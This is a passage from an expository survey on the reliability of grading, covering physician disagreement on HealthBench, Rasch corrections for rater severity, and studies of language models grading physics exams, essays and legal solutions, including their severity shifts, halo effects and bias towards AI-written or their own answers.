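- **Firm opinions.** On each contentious case, half of all physicians would always say "met" and the other half would always say "not met".
- **Wavering.** On each contentious case, every physician is undecided and might give either verdict, depending on the day.

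Two randomly chosen physicians would disagree on 22.5% of cases whether physicians hold firm but differing opinions on the contentious cases or waver on them. Adding more physicians would identify those cases, but the verdicts on them would split evenly under both explanations. Only asking the same physicians again would distinguish the explanations, because physicians with firm opinions would repeat every verdict, while wavering physicians would change 22.5% of theirs.

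No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently and how much from firm differences of opinion. The distinction matters to developers because inconsistency averages out when more physicians grade each case, while firm differences may reflect a question that the rubric needs to settle.

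A small study of statistics grading did include repeat gradings. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024), an instructor and four undergraduates scored 63 students' answers to four questions, then scored them again about ten weeks later. Each answer could get 0, 1 or 2 points. The weighted kappa between the instructor's first and second scores was 0.82.

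Two graders can hardly agree with each other more than their own consistency allows. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, the limit is roughly the square root of the product of their self-agreement figures:

| Undergraduate | Agreement with own earlier scores | Estimated limit on agreement with the instructor | Actual agreement, first and second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57, 0.58 |
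| F | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| G | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73, 0.73 |
| H | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71, 0.68 |

F and G disagreed with the instructor about as much as expected from their own inconsistency. E and H may have had lasting disagreements with him, although each kappa has a margin of error of up to about 0.1. Some of the apparent inconsistency could also be learning, since the undergraduates spent the ten weeks grading other work.

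### Correcting for strict and lenient graders

Generalizability theory estimates how much graders differ in severity, but it doesn't adjust anyone's score for having had a strict grader, as *Rasch-based Generalizability Theory* points out. The many-facet Rasch model does. It adds the grader's severity to the ability and difficulty of the ordinary Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

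P_k is the probability that the answer gets score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, ρ is the severity of the grader, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up to score k. If an average grader is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5, a grader whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 5 only 27% of the time. The model uses each grader's scores to estimate ρ, then adjusts for it when estimating θ.

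Under this model, a strict grader and a lenient one should give the same answer different scores. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) therefore puts more weight on each grader's consistency than on agreement between graders.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to 6,312 news-summary ratings that OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. The paper's version of the Rasch model estimates τ_k separately for each rater, so it can also account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

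The correction changed the ranking considerably. T5 had the highest average score, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, the human-feedback model and a smaller one trained in a similar way ranked above every other source, including the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that a particularly severe rater, who also favoured the middle of the scale, had graded the summaries from the model that ranked first after the correction.

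Severity may not have caused the whole change. According to the paper, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater would lower every source's average by a similar amount and leave the ranking much the same. The coverage can't have been complete, though, because 639 articles with 19 summaries each would have required more than 12,000 ratings.

The human-feedback model had already moved up to second place under a simpler Rasch-type model with no rater terms. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the full model to each source separately because a joint model could not be estimated, so the 19 sets of results may not be on quite the same scale. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

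Any such correction depends on graders overlapping in what they score. If one grader scores only system X and another scores only system Y, a one-point gap could come from the systems or from the graders, and no statistical model can separate the two. Assigning graders to systems at random, or having every grader score every system, is safer than relying on a correction afterwards.

Correcting for physicians' severity would do little to reduce disagreement on HealthBench, where differences in severity account for only 2.4% of the variance. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Severity could still distort a comparison between systems if only a few physicians graded each one. The physicians' pass rates had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points after adjusting for the criteria, so two equally good systems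 could easily appear several points apart.

### Training and discussion

Physics education researchers usually deal with disagreement by having graders discuss it. Docktor and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Assessing student written problem solutions*. They used a general rubric for physics problems, which gives 0 to 5 points for each of five skills, such as choosing suitable principles and applying them to the situation. One of the rubric's developers and an experienced high school teacher separately scored 20 solutions to a problem, discussed every disagreement, and moved on to the next problem.

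The raters' weighted kappa rose from 0.52 on the first problem to 0.79 on the eighth. Both figures come from scores the raters gave before discussion, so they had learned something that carried over to new problems. But kappa fell to 0.57 on the fifth problem, where the teacher seems to have had a narrower idea of what counted as evidence of a skill. When the raters returned to the first problem a month later, kappa was 0.94, but they had already agreed on scores for those solutions.

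Written training was less effective. Eight experienced graduate students scored a set of solutions, read the developers' scores and reasons for three of those solutions, and then scored more. The share of their scores within one point of the developers' rose from 74% to 85% in mechanics and from 81% to 88% in electricity and magnetism, but their weighted kappas after training were only 0.41 and 0.43. Discussion probably helps more than reading, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the first pair also had far more practice.

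Three of the four undergraduates in Beckman and colleagues' study agreed more closely with the instructor during a week of training that included discussion and writing their own rubrics. The most experienced did not improve. At first the four had only a model solution and spoken instructions, and their weighted kappas with the instructor ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. By the fifth day the range was 0.57 to 0.73. They had also switched to a much more detailed rubric by then, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the training.

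### Two colleagues or a large pool of experts

In many physics studies, the graders are two colleagues who can discuss every disagreement. In *Identifying Differences In Diagnostic Skills Between Physics Students* (2016), two researchers each graded about ten students, discussed how to apply the criteria, and reached at least 80% agreement. In generalizability theory, such a pair is a fixed set of graders. Their agreement shows how consistently those two score, but a third person who missed the discussion may apply the rubric differently.

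HealthBench's 186 physicians could form more than 17,000 pairs, so they can't all settle their differences in conversation. A smaller group would have to discuss disputed answers and write its decisions into the rubric for everyone else, as the CCMI's developers did for the ambiguous contour map.

This kind of training would probably reduce disagreement on HealthBench, since some of that disagreement appears to come from missing information and unclear criteria. It is much less certain that training could raise kappa to the level of the physics tests, because CURrENT's questions mostly have one correct answer and a few acceptable arguments, while physicians must often decide whether advice is good enough for a patient they have never met.

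Developers could run a fairly simple experiment to find out how much disagreement is removable. One group of physicians would discuss a batch of disputed answers and write down what they decided. Other physicians would then grade new answers, some with this guidance and some without it, and grade a portion of them twice. If physicians agreed with each other more when they had the guidance, that would suggest the criteria contain ambiguity that better wording can remove. If they changed their verdicts on the second grading, that would reveal slips and wavering, which more graders can average out.

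Some disagreements would remain after all of this. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old reports mild chest pain after exercise, and the AI recommends seeing a doctor within a week. Two physicians may agree on the facts and on the meaning of "recommends care with appropriate urgency", but one thinks a week is fine and the other wants the patient seen that day. A rubric could make their verdicts match by requiring same-day care, but someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Without a good reason to choose one standard, recording that half the physicians found the answer acceptable would be more accurate.

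## Language models as graders of physics work

Training people to grade alike takes hours, and they still disagree on some answers afterwards. A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of answers in a day, so physicists have tested whether its marks match those of experienced human graders. How well they match depends heavily on the kind of work being graded.

### Questions, essays and plots

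The broadest of these tests took place at Durham University. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, used five models of the generation released in late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The models marked four kinds of work that people had already marked:

- **Exam answers.** There were 771 answers to Durham exam questions, most worth 3 to 6 marks. The people who set the questions had marked them.
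- **Curriculum answers.** There were 1,151 answers to questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most worth 1 or 2 marks. The human mark was the majority verdict of three markers.
- **Essays.** There were 55 scripts, each containing five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people had marked every script out of 100.
- **Plots.** There were 1,400 graphs from 100 laboratory-course submissions. Three people had scored each graph from 0 to 5. Only GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini marked these, because the other two models didn't accept images.

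Real students' answers to the exam and curriculum questions weren't available, so the models marked answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The error in the table is the average difference from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The errors are for the average of the five models' marks, except for the plots.

| Work, and what the models received | Error | Rank correlation with human marks |
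|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, no solution | 22% | 0.70 |
| Curriculum answers, no solution | 13% | 0.85 |
| Curriculum answers, correct solution | 8% | 0.89 |
| Curriculum answers, false solution | 32% | 0.77 |
| Essays, no guidance | 13% | 0.09 |
| Essays, marking guidance | 13% | −0.04 |
| Essays, guidance and example scripts | 3% | 0.03 |
| Plots, single models | 6–10% | 0.84–0.91 |

The models did best where a marker could look for something definite, such as a number or a labelled axis. On the curriculum questions, single human markers differed from the majority verdict by 5% on average, so the models were somewhat less accurate even when given the correct solution. This comparison slightly favours the human markers, because each marker's verdict counted towards the majority. Each exam answer had only one human mark, so some of the 22% may come from inconsistent marking by the question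 setters.

The good result for plots applies to a narrow task, and the models saw the student's notebook up to the plotting code, which the human markers did not. The plots also varied more in quality than the essays, which made them easier to rank. The standard deviation of the human totals was 22% of the maximum for plots and 6% for essays.

### Marking against a false solution

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether the models checked the physics themselves by giving them wrong solutions to the curriculum questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced these solutions by making one change to the correct answer, such as flipping its sign, doubling the main number or moving the decimal point.

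The models mostly followed the solution they were given, even when it was false. On 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the models' errors were roughly 4–12% with the correct solution or none, but 29–60% with the false one. They could recognise most of these answers as correct, yet marked many of them down when the solution disagreed. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict about credit, and a teaching assistant given the same instructions might have done the same.

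The false solutions did much less damage to the ranking, presumably because they led the grader to mark down correct answers but seldom to give marks to wrong ones. Even so, a model grader is a poor safeguard against faulty reference answers like those in Humanity's Last Exam.

Yeadon and colleagues also looked for curriculum answers on which all five models gave the opposite verdict to the human markers:

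| | No solution | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| All five models gave full marks, human mark was zero | 13 | 2 |
| All five models gave zero, human mark was full | 9 | 12 |

In one over-credited answer, GPT-3.5 gave the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4.2 × 10⁶ N, which is the force from the water alone. The textbook's answer of 2.8 × 10⁷ N includes the force from the air above the pool. Most errors of this kind disappeared when the grader had a solution, because it could compare the answer with a definite number.

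Solutions don't help a grader that is too rigid. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. GPT-3.5 calculated 9.361 yards, which the textbook rounded to 9.4, but all five models gave GPT-3.5's answer a score of zero. Other rejected answers were reasonable order-of-magnitude estimates, or sound explanations in unexpected words. The increase from 9 to 12 is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that solutions corrected this fault. A rubric that states the rounding tolerance and lists alternative arguments, as CURrENT's does for the narrowing wire, would be more likely to correct it.

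### Essays without a stable human standard

The near-zero correlations for essays may not show that the models failed, because the human markers barely agreed with each other either. The five markers' ICC was 0.035, with a margin of error that included zero. Two markers differed by 6.8 points on average on the same script, close to the 6.9 points expected if they had drawn their marks at random from the overall distribution of human marks, which had a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

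Averaging five markers improves matters only slightly. With an ICC of 0.035 for one marker, the reliability of the average is

5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035) = 0.15

Even a perfect judge of the quality the markers had in common would therefore correlate with their average mark at only about √0.15, or 0.4. If the true ICC is zero, the marks have nothing in common for a model to predict. The data can't show whether the models judge physics essays well, because there is no dependable ranking to compare them with.

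The example scripts show how misleading a low error can be. Without them, the models' marks averaged 52.4, well below the human average of 66.3, and had a standard deviation of 11.0. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models five scripts with marks ranging from low to high, the models' average rose to 64.0, their standard deviation fell to 4.3, and the error of their combined mark fell from 13.4 points to 3.2. But they ranked the scripts no better than before. The models learned from the examples where marks usually fall, but they could hardly have learned what a good essay looks like, because the marks on the examples were themselves mostly noise.

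Giving every script 66 without reading it would probably have come even closer to the five-marker averages. An ICC of 0.035 implies that those averages had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, so a constant mark would miss them by only about 2.3 points on average.

### Partial credit in handwritten exams

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used a newer model, GPT-5.5, to grade 10,364 scanned pages of real students' work from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university quantum mechanics exam. The model used the examiners' own rubrics, which covered partial credit, common errors and alternative methods.

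After a first round, the researchers studied where GPT-5.5 and the examiners had disagreed. For the second round, they told the model to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark. They also clarified the rubrics for three questions.

| Agreement with the official marks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Question parts with exactly the same mark | 63% | 70% |
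| Question parts more than one point apart | 13% | 7% |
| Same mark on parts where the examiner gave partial credit | 25% | 33% |
| Members of the top ten in the national exam (350 students) | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Members of the final team (26 candidates) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Course grades in quantum mechanics | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

GPT-5.5 picked the same Olympiad team as the examiners both times, though in a different order, despite many disagreements over single parts. Each candidate's score for team selection combined 73 parts, so errors had many chances to cancel out. GPT-5.5 did much worse at picking the top ten in the national exam, which had only 12 parts and far more students, whose scores were probably closer together. Pathak and colleagues don't report the gap between the fifth and sixth candidates' scores for team selection. If it was wide, even a mediocre grader could have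 picked the same team.

The improvement in the second round is probably somewhat overstated too, since the researchers wrote the new instructions in response to disagreements over students' scores, then tested them on the same students. Still, one of the clarified rubrics shows what can help. Students had to draw and describe how Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, rotates a state towards the answer. The original rubric gave 1 point for a correct diagram and 2 for a detailed mathematical description. GPT-5.5 gave 2 of the 3 points to a student who had drawn a circuit and described the method in words.

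Like Tang and colleagues' checklist, the new rubric listed specific things for the grader to look for. Its five elements, such as labelled axes and a rotation by 2θ, were each worth half a point or a point. GPT-5.5 then gave the same student 0.5, matching the examiner. Across 40 answers, exact agreement on this question rose from 15% to 45%.

Other disagreements are about how many marks to deduct for a mistake. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten solution that used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two charged plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave 4 out of 5. The human marker gave 1, on the grounds that the wrong distance invalidated everything calculated from it. Many physics teachers would agree with Gemini's mark. The rubric needs a rule for errors carried forward,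 because without one it is hard to call either mark wrong.

### Compressed scores and halo

Donaldson and colleagues also tested two sets of models on typed answers, with very different results. The models graded GPT-4o's answers to 18 university physics questions using a mark scheme. The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's percentage from the human one:

| Grader | When it graded | Prediction if the human mark is 0% | Prediction if the human mark is 100% |
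|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | March 2025 | 88% | 99% |
| o3-mini-high | March 2025 | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2026 | 10% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | January 2026 | 2% | 98% |

The o1 model gave nearly all its marks in the top part of the scale, so a worthless answer and an excellent one could differ by only 11 points. The newest models used most or all of the scale.

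In 2025, the models marked three answers to each question at once. Donaldson and colleagues suggest that this caused a halo effect, in which the quality of the first answer influenced the marks for the other two. They didn't measure the effect, and in 2026 they changed both the models and the procedure, submitting each answer separately. The change of models may have mattered more, since o3-mini-high marked answers in batches and GPT-5.1 marked them one at a time, yet their results in the table are almost identical.

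Halo can also occur within one answer, when a general impression affects the scores on separate criteria, as seemed to happen when GPT-4-32k graded the thermodynamics exam. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to measure this effect in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve models graded 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, and most also graded 1,400 English essays.

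In the first comparison, the models appeared slightly more prone to halo than trained human graders, but the models and the people had graded different essays on different criteria. When both scored the same traits of the same essays, one of the two human graders showed at least as much halo as every model. Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

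Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo effect, with the median correlation between score residuals falling from 0.31 to 0.16. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, scores criteria separately by default.

### Severity and version changes

The largest effect in the audit was how harshly the models graded. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. All twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation would not have seen this 219-point difference. On the English essays, the two trained human graders' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15–33% of it.

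Replacing a model with a newer version also changed its severity, in all five cases that Sunkavalli examined:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams would see its students' average fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well on both. Schools can't always keep using the old version. During the study, the provider stopped offering Sonnet 4, so that model never graded the English essays.

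The remedy is to have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect the four larger changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100. A sample scored by people can be used in the same way to correct a grader that is harsher or more lenient than they are, but only partly. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Adjusting for Nova Lite's average severity on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of all the essays then passed when they should have failed, because the adjustment did not remove its disagreements with people about particular essays.

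These were language essays, and the human reference scores for the Portuguese ones came from websites where students submit practice work. Different reference scores would raise or lower all the models' results together, without changing the differences between them.

### Choosing which marks to check

If most of a model's marks are right, people could save time by checking only the doubtful ones. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024) used item response theory to find the doubtful marks on the same thermodynamics exam, which GPT-4o converted to text and GPT-4-Turbo graded ten times.

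They used a version of the Rasch model with an extra quantity, a, for how sharply a criterion separates strong students from weak ones:

P(credit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 1.5 and a student's ability θ is 1.5 units above the criterion's difficulty b, the expected credit is about 0.90. If GPT-4-Turbo gives only 0.30, the gap is 0.60. That exceeds a limit of 0.20, so a teaching assistant would grade the criterion instead. Under a stricter option, people review every refusal of credit, so the model alone can never take marks away.

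Tighter limits reduced the share of grading that GPT-4-Turbo handled but made its marks more accurate. The R² between its marks and the teaching assistants' was 0.91 when it handled about half of the grading and 0.96 when it handled a fifth.

The method detects marks that are surprising for a particular student, and these are not always wrong. When an able student makes a real mistake, the correct mark triggers a check, which takes a little time. The method misses a wrong mark that fits the student's other results. And because the abilities and difficulties are estimated from the model's own marks, a criterion on which the model is too generous to everyone looks easy.

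Asking the model to rate its confidence has a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 did this when it graded 1,898 question parts from the Olympiad selection camp. It labelled 1,724 of its grades as high confidence and requested no review of them, but 87 of these differed from the official mark by more than a point. According to the published percentages, about 150 grades in total were that far off, so more than half of the large disagreements would not have been reviewed.

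Disagreement between models can work better for finding marking errors on questions with a single right answer. If models disagree about whether a number is right, at least one of them must be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues calculated what would happen if people re-marked the 20% of curriculum answers on which the five models' marks varied most. Those answers contained 59% of the total error, and the average error on the rest was 6.5%, compared with 12.7% across all the answers. For plots, this method was no better than choosing answers to re-mark at random, and for essays it was worse.

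### Why repeated runs and several models are not independent graders

Averaging can't remove an error that every score shares, and running a model again mostly reproduces its earlier scores. At temperature 0, one of the models Sunkavalli tested gave identical scores every time, so ten runs would have provided no more information than one.

In the main experiment, each model scored every Portuguese essay at least three times at a higher temperature. The resulting variances make it possible to estimate how far a score would typically be from the average of a very large pool of similar models:

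| Scores averaged | Typical distance, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One model, one run | 98 |
| One model, unlimited runs | 88 |
| Twelve models, one run each | 28 |

Unlimited runs of one model barely improve the score, because most of its error comes from the model's severity and its consistent tendency to score particular essays too high or too low. Using twelve models helps far more, but only brings the score closer to the one models in general would give. The twelve models' average was 88 points below the human reference, and adding similar models would not close that gap.

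Models also make the same mistakes. Grading without a solution, the five models in the Durham study had average errors of 9% to 19% on curriculum answers. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of answers that all five got completely wrong would be at most 0.03 out of 1,151. In fact, they unanimously contradicted the human mark on 22. The human markers may have been wrong about a few of these, and some answers are deceptive, so careful human graders would share some errors too. But agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent graders would be.

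This may be why combining the models gained so little. On the exam answers, the combined mark had an error of 21.6% and a rank correlation of 0.696, compared with 20.2% and 0.690 for Claude alone.

### Model consensus and human judgment

How far the models' shared view differs from people's depends on the rubric. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human graders on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. "Task quality" was about whether an answer met constraints that a grader could verify, while the other two rubrics relied more on opinion. The table gives the average correlations between pairs of graders:

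| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Estimated correlation between the two groups' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two rubrics, the models agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but the models agreed much less well with people. The last column estimates how well the average score from unlimited models would correlate with the average score from unlimited people. It is the correlation between a model and a person, divided by the square root of the product of the model-model and person-person correlations, which is a standard correction for noise in single graders' scores. If the models' only problem were noise, the result would be 1. The estimate is much closer to 1 for the verifiable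 rubric. This fits the difference between curriculum questions and essays at Durham, although essay markers there also disagreed among themselves.

Some of these models are old, but the newer ones that Han and Kim tested on news summaries also came to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. The models' agreement with human experts was slightly higher after the control edits than after the edits to disputed criteria (Kendall's τ of 0.516 against 0.494), though this difference could be due to chance.

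Disagreement among models can still be useful for deciding which criteria to keep. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, had at least three models apply every criterion to a set of answers, and scored the criterion by how often they all agreed:

(1 + answers on which all models agree) / (2 + all answers)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a criterion from getting an extreme score from very few answers. If the models agree on 17 of 20 answers, the score is 18/22, or 0.82, and the criterion passes the strictest limit of 0.80. If they agree on 15, the score is 0.73 and the researchers drop the criterion. On a legal benchmark, dropping low-scoring criteria raised the kappa between the models' majority verdict and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74. With only two models, the method didn't help.

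This doesn't contradict the result for news summaries, because someone rewriting a disputed criterion can choose the wrong reading, while dropping the criterion removes the dispute. But after criteria are dropped, the two kappas describe different sets of criteria, so the increase doesn't mean the models became better graders. They were still too lenient, marking 56–63% of criteria as met when people marked 47%. How much the models agreed with each other on a criterion was only weakly related to how well they matched people on it, with a correlation of 0.13.

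Dropping criteria also changes what the test measures. At the strictest limit, Chen and colleagues kept fewer than half of the criteria for two sets of financial tasks. Some of the criteria they dropped were probably badly written, but others may have been hard to apply because they required judgment. Graders of the CUE would probably agree more if the test gave no points for explanations, but explanations were the main reason its developers chose free response.

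## How model-written answers differ from student answers

An agreement figure depends on both the grader and the answers being graded. The physics figures come from answers written by students working alone under a time limit. AI systems produce a different mix of answers, so a grader who scores student answers consistently may be more or less consistent on AI answers.

### Blanks, length and polish

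Some students give up on a question. Zwolak and Manogue report that on Oregon State's question about whether an arrangement of charges has a dipole moment of zero, 17.4% of 86 students wrote nothing and 24.4% wrote "I don't know". Any two graders would score those 36 papers as zero without consulting the rubric.

Such easy cases raise agreement. Suppose two graders judge the other 50 answers against a yes-or-no criterion:

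| | The 50 attempts | All 86 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 20 | 20 |
| Both graders fail | 20 | 56 |
| Graders disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 88% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The graders are no more consistent in the second column. The ICC can rise even more, because blanks widen the range of scores. If the attempts average 3 points out of 5, with a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the ICC is 0.67 for the attempts alone and 0.91 with blanks included.

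The number of blanks also depends on how hard students try. Oregon State's students took the same 12 questions again about ten months later, just after a summer break. On six of them, blanks and "I don't know" made up 20% to 46% of the second set of responses. Only 78% of students said they took the second test at least somewhat seriously, compared with 95% for the first. Zwolak and Manogue report that blanks and "I don't know" made up less than 15% of responses on the first test for every question except one about boundary conditions, but that is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 42% for the dipole question.

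AI systems rarely leave an answer blank. In *BenGER*, the test of German legal reasoning, 12 systems each had 581 published exam cases to solve, and only 4 of the 6,972 possible solutions are missing. This completeness comes partly from the procedure. The researchers excluded malformed and very short outputs. They also replaced 1,072 solutions that had hit the length limit with new ones written under a higher limit, whereas students who run out of time don't get to retake the exam with more time.

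Weak AI answers can also be long and tidy. About one in seven of the legal solutions were over 2,000 words long but earned at most half the marks for applying the law to the facts and for depth. The rate was highest among the strongest systems, at 20%. Another 8% of the solutions were well organised but argued from the wrong legal rules. An AI model assigned these marks, so the counts are approximate.

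Errors can be hard to spot in orderly work. Xie and colleagues had a language model check each step of 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. In the solutions with a correct final answer, it marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong. In the Durham study of physics marking, Yeadon and colleagues found that all five model graders gave full marks to 13 wrong answers, all of them numerical with suitable units and notation. The graders sometimes missed errors even when they had the correct solution. For a question about the force on a cork, the solution was 5,760 N. GPT-3.5 used the wrong area and got about 5,882 N, but all five graders accepted its answer.

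An AI answer may also cover several possibilities. The CUE's rubric for the charged sphere gives 3 points for choosing Gauss's law and 1 for direct integration. A student with 50 minutes for the whole test will usually name one method, but a language model might recommend Gauss's law, describe integration as an alternative and suggest superposition as a check. The rubric doesn't specify whether to score the best method, the first one, or the failure to choose one.

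Hedging creates a similar problem. On the CUE question that sets the potential to zero at the centre of a sphere, a model might answer that the potential far away is "negative here, but zero under the usual convention". One grader could see this as extra understanding, and another as giving two answers in case one is right. Student answers would seldom have raised this issue when the rubric was written.

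### Replacing a human reviewer

*BenGER* directly compares how well model graders handle human and AI writing. For each of 15 legal cases, the researchers selected one solution by an unaided person, one by a person using AI, and one by an AI system. Three reviewers from a pool of five scored each solution out of 100 without knowing who had written it. The paper counts the first two kinds as human-written, so half of its 30 "human-written" solutions were written with help from AI.

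The main analysis uses a test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025 for deciding whether a model can replace a human reviewer:

1. Take one reviewer and the solutions that this reviewer scored.
2. For each solution, check whether the model's score or the reviewer's is closer to the scores of the other two reviewers.
3. Calculate how often the model is at least as close as the reviewer, and how often the reviewer is at least as close as the model. The model wins if a statistical test shows that the reviewer's share is not ahead by 15 percentage points or more. This margin allows for the model being cheaper.
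4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The winning rate is the share of reviewers against whom the model wins, and it must be at least 0.5.

GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, for a winning rate of 0.60. On AI-written solutions it won against none. The result was the same when the researchers used the scores of the person who had written the case as the standard. They also tested five other model graders. The last two columns average the published figures for the five reviewers:

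| Model grader | Winning rate, human-written | Winning rate, AI-written | At least as close as the reviewer, human-written | At least as close as the reviewer, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 62% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 54% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 57% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | 58% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | 56% | 45% |
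| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41% | 28% |

The winning rates exaggerate the difference because each reviewer scored up to 21 human-written solutions but only 7 to 11 AI-written ones, and a win is harder to prove with a small sample. GPT-5.4-mini earned a win for being at least as close as one reviewer on 62% of 21 human-written solutions, but not for being at least as close as another on 67% of nine AI-written solutions. Opus 4.7 came closer to the reviewers on AI-written solutions than on human-written ones, yet its winning rate fell from 0.60 to 0.20.

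The pass is also fragile because there were only five reviewers. The winning rate moves in steps of 0.20, so GPT-5.4-mini would have failed on human-written solutions if it had lost to one more reviewer. The 95% interval for its winning rate of 0.60 runs from about 0.15 to 0.95.

Still, five of the six model graders were as close as the reviewer less often on AI-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the reviewers' average also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, though with so few solutions this could easily be chance. The AI-written solutions don't seem to have been harder for people to grade, since the reviewers' agreement (ICC) was 0.69 on them and 0.71 on unaided human work. Agreement was lowest, at 0.46, on solutions people wrote with AI. This evidence is too limited to establish that model graders are worse on AI-written answers, but it is a good reason to check them on such answers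 before relying on their grades.

### Favouritism towards AI writing

Most of the legal graders were also more generous to AI-written solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' average and AI-written ones 18.2 points above it. Four other graders were more lenient on AI-written solutions by smaller amounts, and only Gemini's difference was clearly too large to be chance. GPT-5.4-mini stayed within half a point of the reviewers on both kinds of solution.

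A study of physics essays at Durham found the opposite. Human markers gave human-written and AI-written essays almost the same average mark, 66.2 and 66.4. The model graders gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones in nearly every condition. Without marking guidance, the error of their combined mark was 5.4 points larger on the AI-written essays. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that favouritism towards AI-written essays had not inflated the models' agreement with human markers.

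That conclusion is reasonable, but the equal averages from human markers don't show that the essays were equally good. The markers barely agreed with each other on any of the essays, so they might have missed a real difference in quality that the models detected. The comparison also groups all the AI-written essays together, so it can't show whether a model favours its own writing.

Favouring one's own writing is a separate problem, and dividing the grading into criteria doesn't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another's answers and their own. They first used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. This gave them the correct verdicts, and they could calculate

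self-preference ratio = (own failures wrongly marked as met) / (unrelated models' failures wrongly marked as met)

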